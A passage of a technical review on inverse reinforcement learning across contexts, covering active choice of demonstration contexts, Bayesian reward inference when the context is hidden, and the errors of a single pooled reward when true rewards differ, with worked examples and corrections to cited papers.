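For a new context outside the set, the bound has a second term. It is proportional to the new context's curvature in directions that none of the available contexts reveal, so it grows with how much those directions matter in the new context. The term is zero if there are no such directions, which is similar to the condition from Rolland and colleagues. The designer can reduce it only by adding different contexts to the set, not by collecting more demonstrations in the existing ones.

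### Results with random dynamics

Villin and colleagues tested the method on small random problems with 20 states, five actions and a separate weight for each of the 100 state-action pairs. The learner had ten contexts and 100 demonstrations. They then measured its worst regret over 1,000 new contexts and averaged this over 20 runs.

In some sets of contexts, every pair was about equally different. In others, some contexts resembled each other and others stood apart. The table gives the worst regret multiplied by 100:

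| Method | Evenly different contexts | Unevenly different contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (2024) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copying the demonstrator in one context | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Learning the reward in one context | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When the contexts differed from each other by similar amounts, the rule picked them about equally often, so it did little better than cycling through them. In the uneven sets, it mostly picked the most isolated context and those whose rewards transferred well to the others. Cycling did barely better in these sets than copying the demonstrator in a single context, so demonstrations from many contexts don't help much if most of them provide the same evidence.

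These differences are modest in absolute terms. If Villin and colleagues scaled the weights to the maximum length they allowed, a typical trajectory earned about 9 points, and the worst regret in the table is under 3% of that. The theory doesn't explain the advantage over cycling, because there were only ten contexts and probably many more than ten directions to learn.

The cycling phase was unnecessary here. On the uneven sets of contexts, spending a third of the budget on it raised regret by about 15%, and spending the whole budget on it roughly tripled regret. Villin and colleagues see it as a safeguard with little downside against bad early estimates.

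They also tried choosing every context in advance, using the curvature for a demonstrator who acts at random. This would suit a designer who has the expert for only one day. It did nearly as well on the random problems, with worst regrets for the uneven sets between 12.64 and 15.14 on the same scale, but it did worse than cycling in mazes.

### Why an unsolvable maze can help

The maze experiment used 100 layouts of a 7 by 7 grid, in which the demonstrator earned points by waiting in any of three goal squares. Active choice from the start needed 20 trajectories to match what cycling achieved with 100. The two-phase version caught up with active choice from the start after about 60 trajectories.

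The rule often chose mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. If the rest of such a maze is open, a soft-optimal demonstrator moves uniformly at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally good. A demonstrator heading for a goal gives less evidence about how good the squares are, because those along its route might be attractive in themselves.

The two-room example works the same way. If switching never works in context B, a demonstrator who tries it half the time shows that the attempt itself has no penalty. The learner can then use context A to find out how much better room 2 is. This is why an impossible task produced the largest principal angle.

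The usefulness of unsolvable mazes depends on the features and the demonstrator, though. This learner had 245 weights, one for each combination of square and action, and an unsolvable maze could settle many of them at once. With only three features, one for waiting at each goal, it would have learned nothing from the same maze, because none of the features could occur. The demonstrator was simulated, whereas a person with no way to the goal might search for a gap in the wall or give up and sit down, and the learner would treat either as evidence about the reward.

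### Teaching with several kinds of feedback

A teacher who already knows the weights can choose contexts more efficiently than a learner who has to guess. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* describes how such a teacher could use four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, choices between two trajectories, corrections and emergency stops. Each piece of feedback shows that one trajectory is at least as good as another, so it gives the learner constraints of the form

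w·(Φ(better) − Φ(worse)) ≥ 0,

where Φ is a trajectory's discounted feature total.

The teacher lists every distinct constraint that feedback in the training contexts could produce. It then repeatedly picks the context that adds the most constraints not yet covered, until the chosen contexts cover the whole list. Finally, it selects pieces of feedback within those contexts in the same way.

The best kind of feedback depends on how much is available. In an example with five pieces of feedback from one context, demonstrations narrowed down the weights most, because each one compares the expert's actions with all the alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow down the weights most, because they can also rank two bad trajectories, which demonstrations of optimal behaviour can't do.

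The experiments used 50 layouts in each of two grid tasks, with ten layouts held out for testing. The method achieved zero regret on the held-out layouts in one task and nearly zero in the other, where the agent had to avoid lava. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to more regret. With demonstrations alone, the teacher used an average of 4.3 layouts in the first task and 5.5 in the lava task, while random choice used 5.2 and 7.1.

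A person who knew the exact weights could write them down. The results are therefore more useful as a benchmark for how little feedback could be enough than as a procedure for human teachers. The feedback also contained no mistakes, and the teacher knew the dynamics of every training context.

### Learning the reward and planning in the new context together

Sometimes the designer already knows the new context and has records of what happens there, but no expert demonstrations. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimating the reward and planning in the new context together can be more accurate than first estimating the reward from demonstrations in other contexts, then planning as if that estimate were correct.

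The joint method's advantage comes from correcting an error in the first step of the two-step method. The reward estimate depends on fitted values that should satisfy an equation in the original context, but values fitted to limited data rarely satisfy it exactly. The two-step method carries this mismatch into the new context as if it were part of the reward. The joint method in effect estimates how much the mismatch would distort the reward and subtracts that amount, so small mismatches cancel. It does not correct errors in the estimated dynamics of either context.

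Hao and colleagues tested this on simulated sepsis patients, with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. They had 2,500 expert episodes from the original context and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the new one. The joint method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. But the regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, because a large error in the values may not change which treatment looks best. The joint method would therefore be much more useful for predicting how patients will do than for choosing their treatment.

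It also doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the reward. Hao and colleagues fix the reward of the no-treatment action in advance, so a wrong assumption about that reward would carry over to the new context.

### What these methods take for granted

All these methods assume that the demonstrators have the same reward in every context. The rank condition, the principal angles and the curvature cannot test this, because they describe what we could learn from demonstrations if the assumption were true. A context may therefore look ideal for identifying the weights even if the demonstrator has a different reward there.

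Most of the methods also assume a reward that is linear in known features, although Hao and colleagues do not. Villin and colleagues give every state-action pair its own weight in their tests, so linearity doesn't exclude any reward function, and the tests can't show what happens when a short list of features is wrong. The experiments are small too. Even the windy grid and the investment model from Rolland and colleagues have only 400 states each, and Villin and colleagues leave larger problems and learned features to future work.

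Villin and colleagues allow for a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the task, but a single set of mistaken weights must still explain the demonstrator's behaviour in every context.

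## Inferring the reward weights, with the context seen or hidden

Vuorio and colleagues use Bayesian inference to estimate the reward weights w from the demonstrations. The learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over w that describes the designer's initial beliefs. It updates the prior with the demonstrations to get a posterior, which gives the most probable weights and the remaining uncertainty. If the learner knows the context of each demonstration, this inference is close to ordinary regression. If the context is hidden, the learner can mistake an effect of the context for something the demonstrator wants.

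### From demonstrations to a posterior

The calculation starts from the successor features ψ_c(s,a) of a demonstrator who acts optimally after taking action a in state s and context c. At the junction, where the demonstrator makes only one choice, these equal the feature expectations of braking early and braking late.

The likelihood is the probability of an observed action for given weights. It is the simpler soft-optimal formula, with ψ_c(s,a)·w as the value of the action:

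p(a|s,c,w) = exp(ψ_c(s,a)·w/λ) / Σₐ′ exp(ψ_c(s,a′)·w/λ).

The prior is Gaussian, a bell curve centred on w₀ with variance σ₀² for each weight. If D stands for all the demonstrations and cᵢ for the context of demonstration i, the logarithm of the posterior is

log p(w|D) = Σᵢ Σₜ log p(aₜ|sₜ,cᵢ,w) − |w − w₀|²/(2σ₀²) + constant.

The outer sum runs over demonstrations and the inner sum over the steps in each. The context affects a term only through the successor features. The weights are the same in every term, so summer and winter trips contribute to the same sum.

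The learner finds the peak by repeatedly moving w along the gradient,

(1/λ) Σᵢ Σₜ [ ψᵢ(sₜ,aₜ) − E ψᵢ(sₜ,a′) ] − (w − w₀)/σ₀²,

where ψᵢ is short for the successor features in context cᵢ, and the expectation is over the actions a′ that the current weights predict. Each bracket is the difference between what the demonstrator chose and what the learner expected. The last term pulls the weights back towards the prior.

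Suppose the learner has 100 summer trips, 86 with late braking, and 100 slush trips, 50 with late braking. Late braking in slush causes a skid 10% of the time, and λ is 1. With w = (0, 0), the learner predicts 50 late-braking trips in each condition. The 36 extra late-braking trips in summer push the weight on seconds down, because braking late saves time. Once w reaches (−1, 0), the learner predicts about 88 in each condition, which is nearly right for summer but 38 too many for slush. The slush trips then push the skid weight down and the weight on seconds back up. The effects of the two conditions cancel only near the true weights, (−1, −20).

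The posterior has no simple formula, so Vuorio and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the peak. The standard covariance of this Gaussian is the inverse of the negative second-derivative matrix of the log posterior. Here it is

[ (1/λ²) Σᵢ Σₜ Cov(ψᵢ(sₜ,a′)) + I/σ₀² ]⁻¹,

where Cov is the covariance of the successor features over the predicted actions. The paper's formula leaves out the inverse and the minus sign, which would make the variances negative. Vuorio (2024), in *Advances in Meta-Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, a thesis that includes the same method, repeats the slip.

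In the example, the prior gives each weight a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30. After the 100 summer trips alone, the standard deviation of the skid weight is still almost exactly 30. Adding the slush trips reduces it to 3.9 and leaves the weight on seconds with a standard deviation of 0.16.

### Learning the successor features

The demonstrations contain only the actions that the expert took, but the likelihood also needs the successor features of the alternatives. Vuorio and colleagues therefore train a neural network on two kinds of data. On expert trajectories, they fit

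ψ_c(s,a) ≈ φ(s,a) + γ ψ_c(s′,a′),

where a′ is the expert's next action. On trajectories from a simulator, which also covers actions the expert avoids, a′ is instead the action with the highest value under the current weights. Training starts with the expert data alone, before the alternating updates of ψ_c and w begin.

The gradient above omits the effect of w on the best policy, but it is still correct because a small change in w has no first-order effect on value through the choice of policy. However, fitting w is a convex problem only while the successor features stay fixed, so the log posterior may have several peaks once the learner recomputes them for each w.

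Vuorio and colleagues say that the learning rate for the weights should be lower than the rate for the successor features, so that the process converges to a stable local optimum. For two of their experiments, they list a rate for the weights that is ten times higher than the rate for the successor features. This may be harmless, since the rates apply to different quantities, but the convergence argument doesn't cover those settings.

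### Temperature and the prior together set the scale

Vuorio and colleagues conclude that the inferred rewards spread further apart when the designer assumes a higher temperature λ. At a high temperature, only a large difference in reward can explain why a demonstrator always picks the better option, whereas a tiny difference is enough at a low temperature.

This conclusion depends on what happens to the prior. After multiplying the gradient by λ, they treat the ratio σ₀²/λ as a single setting, and their argument keeps it fixed. Raising the temperature then also widens the prior. Suppose a demonstrator chooses ten times between two states, always picks the same one, and spends one step there. With one weight per state and a prior mean of zero, the inferred gap between the two rewards is:

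| Temperature λ | Gap with σ₀²/λ fixed at 1 | Gap with σ₀² fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 100 | 9.52 | 0.10 |

With a fixed prior variance σ₀², a very high temperature λ makes the ten choices look random, so the inferred weights stay near the prior. A designer who changes the temperature should therefore check whether the software holds σ₀² or the ratio σ₀²/λ constant. In the tiger-and-gold experiment, Vuorio and colleagues used λ = 0.01 and a ratio of 100, so σ₀² was 1.

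In a single context with unlimited data, a wrong temperature does not change the ranking of policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends this guarantee to a temperature that depends on the reward function, as it might for someone who is more careful when the stakes are higher. With limited data and a prior, the guarantee holds only approximately, because the prior has a fixed scale and most influences the weights that the demonstrations determine least.

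### When the learner doesn't know the context

Suppose half the trips at the junction are in winter, but nobody records the season. The simplest approach is to average the dynamics, so the learner assumes that braking late always has a 25.5% chance of causing a skid. The driver brakes late on 86% of summer trips and almost no winter trips, or 43% of all trips. If the learner is given the correct time penalty of 1 point per second, it infers a skid penalty of about 9 points, while the driver's true penalty is 20.

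This error affects decisions. On a road where braking late causes a skid 15% of the time, braking late is worth −1.35 under the learned reward and braking early is worth −2. The true value of braking late is −3, so the learner wrongly brakes late and loses a point each time. The driver had the same reward in both seasons and acted sensibly in each, so the error comes entirely from the dynamics that the learner assumed.

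*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that none of the standard models of a demonstrator is robust to wrong dynamics or a wrong discount. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of the error and shows that a very mild mistake in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

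### A detour that looks preferred

Vuorio and colleagues give a counterexample with two routes from a start to a goal. The start and the shortcut are worth 0 points, the detour is worth −1, and the goal is worth 2. In one context the shortcut leads to the goal. In the other it leads back to the start, so the demonstrator has to take the detour.

A crude learner that ignores the context might set each state's reward in proportion to how often the demonstrator visits it. If the shortcut is open on 30% of trips, the shortcut gets a reward of 0.3 and the detour gets 0.7, up to a common factor. The learner then ranks the detour above the shortcut, even though the demonstrator takes the detour only when the shortcut is closed. This error occurs whenever the shortcut is open less than half the time.

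Knowing the context removes the confusion. When the shortcut is open, the demonstrator takes it, which shows that the shortcut has a higher reward than the detour. When the shortcut is closed, the demonstrator takes the detour, which shows that the detour followed by the goal is better than the shortcut followed by the start. Together, these choices imply that the goal is worth more than the start. This holds however common each context is.

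The experiment used a similar problem in which the demonstrator returns to the start after reaching the goal, and one of the two contexts had a probability of 0.9. Vuorio and colleagues trained agents on the learned rewards and measured their true return over 100 steps, with eight random seeds. Agents trained on the reward learned with context inference performed as well as agents trained on the true reward. Without context inference, the learned reward gave the shortcut and the detour about the same value, and the agents didn't take the shortcut even when it was open, which lowered their return.

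If the contexts have the same labels as in the counterexample, the shortcut was open 90% of the time. Counting visits would then have ranked the two routes correctly, so something else must explain the failure. A likely cause is that averaging the dynamics makes a closed shortcut look like a random failure. The learner assumes that a demonstrator who ends up back at the start can try again with another 90% chance of success, but the shortcut stays closed for the whole trip.

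This rough calculation assumes that the trip ends at the goal, the discount is 0.9, and the demonstrator is close to perfect (λ = 0.01). Under the averaged dynamics and the true reward, the detour is nearly 1 point worse than trying the shortcut, so the demonstrator should almost never take it, but they take it on 10% of trips. To match that rate, the learner has to shrink the detour's penalty from 1 point to about 0.06. This is consistent with the experiment, where the learned rewards didn't distinguish the two routes.

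### Inferring the context from behaviour

If nobody records the context, the learner can give each possible context a probability and average the gradient over them:

Σᵢ Σ_c p(c|τᵢ,w) × (gradient for demonstration i if its context is c).

Here τᵢ is the trajectory in demonstration i. Its transitions are evidence about the context, since a demonstrator who gets through the shortcut must have found it open. The demonstrator's choices are also evidence, but what they imply about the context depends on the reward weights. For example, a demonstrator who dislikes the detour probably takes it because the shortcut is closed.

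Suppose the learner knows that the shortcut is open 90% of the time and watches ten trips, nine of them through the shortcut. If the detour has a penalty of 1 point, a nearly perfect demonstrator uses the shortcut whenever it is open, which is on 90% of trips. If the detour has no penalty, the demonstrator chooses the two routes equally often when the shortcut is open, and so uses the shortcut on 45% of trips. The observed trips are 93 times as likely under the first reward as under the second.

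This works only because the learner knows how often the shortcut is open. Otherwise, the data would fit equally well if the shortcut were always open and the demonstrator disliked the detour by only 0.022 points, so little that they take it 10% of the time by chance. The learner can't distinguish a strong preference with a hidden obstacle from a weak preference without one by observing more trips of the same kind. Vuorio and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a simulator that produces the contexts with the right frequencies.

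Medical records raise the same difficulty. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure and the records omit it, a standard method concludes that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time. The records are equally consistent with doctors who are always right. Which explanation is more plausible depends on whether the analyst trusts the records or the doctors more.

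Benac and colleagues trust the doctors and ask how much information would have to be missing for the doctors' decisions to look nearly optimal. They first fit one reward to all the records, then freeze it and give each patient's trajectory its own correction, keeping the corrections as small as possible. The total size of the corrections measures how much information may be missing but doesn't identify what is missing. In their experiments, this total grew as they removed more information, and removing unimportant features had little effect. They keep the temperature at 0.3 throughout because changing it would change the size of the corrections needed to explain the same decisions.

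This is a useful warning about a dataset, but it doesn't identify the cause. The corrections apply to the reward, so if a shortcut were closed, the demonstrator would seem to like the detour on that trip.

A learner acting in a hidden context also needs to treat its own actions differently from the demonstrator's. Vuorio illustrates this with five slot machines, one of which pays out more often than the others. The expert knows which one it is and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Seeing the expert play a machine once raises the probability that it is the best one from 20% to 60%. The learner's own first play is a guess, so it should leave the probability at 20% until it sees whether the machine pays out. An imitator trained to continue the expert's sequences treats its own guess as if the expert had chosen it, so it tends to repeat the guess. In Vuorio's calculations,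 this made the imitator do worse than the expert when the payouts were more random than the expert's choices.

### Why the right reward may not be enough

Even a learner with the right reward can fail if it lacks the demonstrator's knowledge. The fruit picker who feels each fruit never turns it around to inspect it, so the demonstrations don't include the inspection that a robot without touch needs to do. In Vuorio's example, an expert who knows where the steep ledges are stays well away from them, while a robot that doesn't know should move slowly and turn back when it detects one.

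The Tiger-Treasure problem is a simple example of this. Finding the tiger gives a reward of −100 and finding the gold gives 10, and each is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent can open a door, which ends the game, or listen for the tiger, which takes one step and gives a reward of −1. The expert knows where the gold is and always opens the door with the gold, so the demonstrations never include listening.

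An agent that copies the expert opens each door half the time. The expected reward is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, and it arrives one step later, so the return is

−45γ.

If listening always reveals the right door, an agent that listens first loses 1 point after one step and gains 10 after two:

−γ + 10γ² = γ(10γ − 1).

The paper prints 10γ − 1, which leaves out one step of discounting. With γ = 0.99, the correct value is 8.81 instead of 8.9, and copying gives −44.55, so the comparison doesn't change.

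Finding the better plan requires a policy that depends on the agent's past observations. The agent starts with a prior probability for each context and updates it after every transition. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected return, given its current beliefs and what it could still learn. A policy that does this perfectly is called Bayes-optimal.

In the experiments, each hint was right 85% of the time. Opening a door after a single hint has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so one hint isn't enough. Ignoring the discount, the best plan is to keep listening until the hints for one door outnumber those for the other by three. This earns about 5.2 points on average, after subtracting the penalty for listening.

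### Pricing exploration

An agent can work out this plan only if it knows that listening loses 1 point, which it can't learn from the demonstrations. The learned reward for listening may be no higher than the one for meeting the tiger, since the expert never does either. The agent would then have no reason to listen and would open a door at random.

Vuorio and colleagues fill the gap with a second prior, over a number k that ranges from −10 to 1. After rescaling the learned reward, they set the reward in the listening states to k times r_max. Since r_max is 10, the true listening penalty of −1 corresponds to k = −0.1.

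Only the mean of this distribution affects the agent's behaviour. The agent never observes rewards while acting, so it can't learn anything more about k, and its expected return depends on k only through the mean. The same applies to the weights, so their posterior covariance doesn't affect the plan either. The covariance is still useful for deciding which demonstrations to collect next, but it doesn't make this agent more cautious about a poorly determined penalty.

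Over ten random seeds, agents with a higher mean k listened longer, took fewer risks and found the gold more often. When the mean reached 1, they listened forever.

If listening has a penalty, the exact value matters less than one might expect. With perfect hints and γ = 0.99, listening once is better than guessing for any penalty below 54.9 points. But if listening has a positive reward, the result depends on what the agent earns after the game ends. If it earns nothing, a listening reward of 0.1 per step makes listening forever as good as finding the gold. The agents in the experiment still opened doors when k was much higher than that, which suggests that rescaling had given the final state a high reward. Designers should check the final state's reward before choosing k, because adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if the final state receives it too.

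The largest test was a maze in which an agent repeatedly looks for the gold and can listen in any square. With a suitable k, the learned reward produced about the same policy as a reward Vuorio and colleagues wrote by hand, and a range of middle values of k worked about as well. Without the exploration prior, the agent began by choosing a door at random.

These experiments leave the hardest parts of the problem to the designer. Vuorio and colleagues gave the learner the true probability of each context given a trajectory, so it never had to estimate that probability. They also told the learner which states were safe to explore. They suggest that in a larger task, a designer could find such states by watching non-expert agents that behave safely. The problems were small, and even in the maze every state had its own weight.

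The method also assumes that the context stays fixed throughout a demonstration. Vuorio points out that this may be too restrictive for driving, where conditions can change along the road. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) allows the information that only the expert sees to change during a demonstration, and treats a fixed context as a special case. However, it addresses copying the expert's behaviour, not recovering a reward.

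### One environment, several sets of weights

*PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same equations for the opposite situation, in which several demonstrators share one environment but want different things, such as drivers on a highway with different destinations. They share the same features, but each demonstrator k has their own weights w_k and successor features ψ_k. The learner knows who produced each trajectory and models that person as soft-optimal with λ = 1. The direction of w_k then describes the person's goal, and its length describes how consistently they pursue it.

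The method also learns the features φ, which Vuorio and colleagues take as given. It first fits ψ_k and w_k to each demonstrator's choices. It then looks for features that are consistent with everyone's successor features:

φ(s,a) ≈ ψ_k(s,a) − γ ψ_k(s′,a′).

Filos and colleagues tested the inferred rewards by training new agents on them. Averaged over three runs, these agents achieved 92% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward in a roundabout simulator, 77% in a coin-collecting grid and 35% in a fruit-collecting video game. An older method that also infers a reward achieved 77%, 73% and 31% on the same tasks.

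PsiPhi-learning attributes every difference in behaviour to the weights, which is reasonable if the environment is the same for everyone but would be a mistake at the junction. Suppose the learner treats the summer and winter trips as trips by two drivers on the same road, with a 25.5% chance of a skid after late braking, and is told that both lose 1 point per second. It would infer a skid penalty of 0.8 points for the summer driver and 39 for the winter driver, although both are the same person, whose penalty is 20.

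## What one shared reward does when the true rewards differ

When the true rewards differ, a learner that assumes a shared reward still explains all the behaviour with one set of weights, called the pooled fit. It attributes differences in reward to differences in context, and the calculation runs normally even though the assumption is false. A learner that gives every demonstrator separate weights can make the opposite error and mistake one driver's response to ice for two different rewards.

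### The limit of the pooled fit

Let w_c be the demonstrator's true weights in context c, and let ρ_c be the share of the demonstrations that come from c. Write μ_c(w) for the feature expectations of a soft-optimal demonstrator with weights w in that context. With unlimited demonstrations, and leaving out the projection, the loss that Villin and colleagues minimise becomes

L(w) = Σ_c ρ_c [ V*_c(w) − w·μ_c(w_c) ].

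They use it for demonstrators who share a reward, but we can also minimise it when the rewards differ. The gradient of the best soft value V*_c(w) is μ_c(w), so the pooled fit w̄ satisfies

Σ_c ρ_c μ_c(w̄) = Σ_c ρ_c μ_c(w_c).

If the true weights are the same everywhere, w̄ equals them and the feature expectations match in every context. Otherwise only their averages across contexts have to match. The learner can predict too many skids in winter and too few in summer, as long as the two errors cancel.

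The curvature H_c gives the rate at which the feature expectations change with the weights, so for small differences μ_c(w̄) − μ_c(w_c) ≈ H_c(w̄ − w_c). Substituting this into the condition above gives

w̄ ≈ (Σ_c ρ_c H_c)⁻¹ Σ_c ρ_c H_c w_c.

The pooled fit is therefore roughly an average of the true weights, with each context counting in proportion to its share of the data times its curvature. A context where skids hardly influence the driver's choices has almost no effect on the fitted skid weight, even if it supplies most of the trips. The inverse exists only for directions that at least one context reveals.

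Because the curvature is a matrix, this average doesn't have to lie between the true values. Take a driver at the junction with the usual weights (−1, −20) in summer and (−1, −40) in slush, where late braking causes a skid 10% of the time. The log-odds of braking late are 1.8 in summer and −2 in slush. Two weights are enough to match two log-odds, so the pooled fit reproduces both exactly, with

w̄ = (−1.11, −42.2).

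Each pooled weight is more extreme than the driver's true weight in either context. The learner loses no reward in summer or in slush, but its weights don't match the driver's in either. On a damp road with a 7% risk of skidding, a driver with the summer weights gains 0.6 points by braking late, but the pooled weights score braking late as a loss of 0.7 points.

### How much reward the compromise loses

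The best soft value V*_c(w) is a curve that follows the highest of many straight lines, one for each policy. At w̄, it touches the line for the policy that is best under w̄. The regret in context c is the height of the curve above that line at the true weights w_c. Villin and colleagues express this height exactly, as an integral of the curvature along the path from w̄ to w_c. If the curvature changes little along the way, the result is

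regret in c ≈ ½ (w_c − w̄)ᵀ H_c (w_c − w̄).

This regret includes the soft-optimal demonstrator's bonus for randomness, and it assumes that the agent using the learned reward acts with the same temperature.

Curvature affects both the regret and the pooled weight w̄. If two contexts supply equal amounts of data about a single feature, the ratio of their regrets is the inverse of the ratio of their curvatures. The context with less curvature has the larger regret because the other context pulls w̄ so far from its true weight.

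### Two rooms with opposite preferences

In the two-room example, attempts to switch rooms always succeed in context A but succeed only half the time in context B. The single feature is "in room 2", and γ = 0.5 and λ = 1 as before. The demonstrator's weight is now 1.2 in A and −1.2 in B, so they like room 2 in A and dislike it in B. The learner sees the same number of decisions from each room in each context.

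With weight w, the log-odds of trying to leave room 1 are w/2 in A and w/3 in B, and the signs reverse in room 2. If we evaluate the curvature at w = 0, it is proportional to the squares of these coefficients, 1/4 and 1/9. The approximation is then

w̄ ≈ (1.2/4 − 1.2/9) / (1/4 + 1/9) = 0.46.

For the exact answer, write σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) for the probability that corresponds to log-odds x. The pooled fit solves

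½ [σ(0.6) − σ(w̄/2)] + ⅓ [σ(−0.4) − σ(w̄/3)] = 0,

which gives w̄ = 0.44. The table compares the demonstrator with an agent that uses this weight. The regrets assume that the agent is equally likely to start in either room.

| | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| True weight | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Pooled weight | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Demonstrator tries to leave room 1 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Agent with the pooled weight tries to leave room 1 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
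| Regret with the pooled weight | 0.035 | 0.075 |
| Regret from acting at random | 0.089 | 0.040 |

In context B, the pooled weight has the wrong sign, and the agent does worse than one that ignores the demonstrations and moves at random. In context A, the sign is right, but the weight is little more than a third of its true size. The pooled weight takes A's sign because switching works better in A, so a preference has more effect on behaviour there. It would turn negative only if B supplied more than 69% of the decisions.

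More data does not correct the pooled weight. Its standard error falls from about 0.05 with 10,000 decisions to about 0.005 with a million, but the estimate stays around 0.44. A Bayesian learner would become almost certain of a weight that is wrong in both contexts.

The regrets look small because the agent is nearly as random as the demonstrator. An agent that maximises the learned reward without randomness goes to room 2 whenever it can and stays there. This is the right plan in A, but in B it loses 0.8 points of true reward, the most any policy can lose.

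### When the approximation breaks down

The formulas assume that the curvature is about the same at the pooled weights as at the true ones. Villin and colleagues bound how fast it can change. For a task of H steps without discounting, with features of length at most B, define

a = (B H(H+1)/λ) × (distance between w̄ and w_c).

The curvature can then change by at most a factor of eᵃ. If a is at most 1, the regret is between 0.26 and 1 times the squared gap measured by H_c, while the approximation uses 0.5. This guarantee holds only for very small differences in the weights, at most 0.009 in a ten-step task with B = 1 and λ = 1. The approximation can also work well for much larger differences. In the two rooms, it gave regrets within a few per cent of the exact ones.

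The approximation fails badly when the demonstrator's choices are close to certain. For example, if the demonstrator faces the same yes-or-no choice in two contexts with equal data, and the log-odds of "yes" are 10 in one and −1 in the other, the exact pooled fit has log-odds of 0.55. The approximation gives −1.0 with the curvature at the true weights, because a demonstrator who almost always chooses "yes" seems to provide no information. With the curvature at zero, it gives 4.5. Solving the exact matching condition numerically is therefore safer when preferences are strong.

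### A feature that stands in for the context

Adding features can hide the disagreement between contexts without resolving it. In the earlier school example, driving fast was worth 2 points on ordinary streets and −8 near schools. Suppose the feature list leaves out schools but includes "driving fast on a tree-lined street". In the training town, trees line every school street and no others. Weights of 2 for driving fast and −10 for driving fast on a tree-lined street fit every trip there, including those the designer holds back for testing.

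In another town, the schools are on streets without trees, and some ordinary streets have trees. The learner drives fast past the schools, losing 8 points each time, and slows down for the trees, losing 2.

The learner can go wrong even when trees and schools are imperfectly correlated. If there are as many school streets as ordinary streets, and trees line 90% of the school streets and 10% of the ordinary ones, the learner infers weights of 1.3 and −3.7 from the choices of a driver with λ = 1. These weights predict that the driver will go fast past a school on a bare street 79% of the time, but the driver does so about 0.03% of the time.

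A feature can do this kind of damage only if the agent's actions change it, so a feature such as "this town has trees" cannot.

### Which modelling errors the theory tolerates

Existing theory describes what happens when a learner has the wrong model of the demonstrator, though it may not apply here. If the learned reward has to rank all policies correctly, a soft-optimal model tolerates errors only in the temperature, as noted earlier. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also considers a weaker standard, under which the learned reward need only have the same best policies as the true one. By that standard, the simpler soft-optimal model, in which the demonstrator expects to act perfectly later, tolerates a demonstrator who chooses actions with any positive probabilities, provided the best actions in each state are the most frequent.

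That tolerance doesn't extend to the discount or the dynamics. Skalse and Abate asked whether a small error in either at least leads to a small error in the reward. To measure the error, they remove as much potential shaping as possible from both rewards, along with any redistribution of reward among next states, and scale what remains to the same length. The resulting distance runs from 0, when the rewards rank policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. They prove that no error in the discount or dynamics is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5. (They describe rewards at this distance as nearly orthogonal, but by their definition the angle is 60°.)

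Potential shaping explains the result for the discount. If the learner assumes a discount γ₁, it can't detect an added reward of γ₁h(s′) − h(s). If the true discount is γ₂, this addition differs from harmless shaping by (γ₁ − γ₂)h(s′). Since the potential h can be arbitrarily large, this term can outweigh the true reward even when the two discounts are nearly equal.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the basic proof shows this only for rewards close to a trivial one, under which all policies are equally good. But requiring rewards to have a certain size doesn't remove the problem, because nearly all of that size could come from shaping.

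These negative results are worst cases over a very large set of rewards. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that they may not hold if the designer restricts the set, and using a short list of features does restrict it. In context A of the two-room example, a learner that assumes a discount of 0.6 instead of 0.5 makes only a modest error, inferring a weight of 1.0 instead of 1.2.

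These results concern one decision process and one true reward, and the mistake is in the model of how that reward leads to behaviour. They are not theorems about weights that depend on the context. A demonstrator who prefers room 2 in context A and room 1 in context B fits the soft-optimal model perfectly in each, and the learner's mistake is to assume that both contexts share one reward.

Villin and colleagues allow for a slightly mistaken demonstrator, and their analysis comes closer to the case of differing rewards because it covers several contexts. If only the assumed temperature is wrong, the error added to their bound grows at most with the square of the relative mismatch. But one set of weights must still explain the demonstrator in every context, which rules out opposite preferences in different contexts.

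Some errors in the demonstrator model look exactly like changes in the weights, so the pooled-fit formula applies to them too. One such error is ignoring a difference in temperature between contexts. In the earlier example, this difference made a single weight look smaller in one room than in the other. With two features, it can also distort the trade-off between them. If the driver at the junction has a temperature of 1 in summer and 2 on ice, the log-odds of braking late are 1.8 in summer and −4 on ice. A learner that assumes a temperature of 1 in both seasons infers the weights (−0.96, −11.8). Under these weights, avoiding a skid is worth about 12 seconds of delay, but the driver would accept 20.

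Differences in patience have a similar effect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share a reward but have different discounts, and shows that a learner that assumes the wrong discounts may rule out the true reward. In the two-room example, suppose the demonstrator's weight is 1.2 in both contexts but the discount is 0.8 in B. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.5 infers a weight of 1.2 from A and 2.4 from B, and wrongly concludes that the demonstrator likes room 2 twice as much in B.

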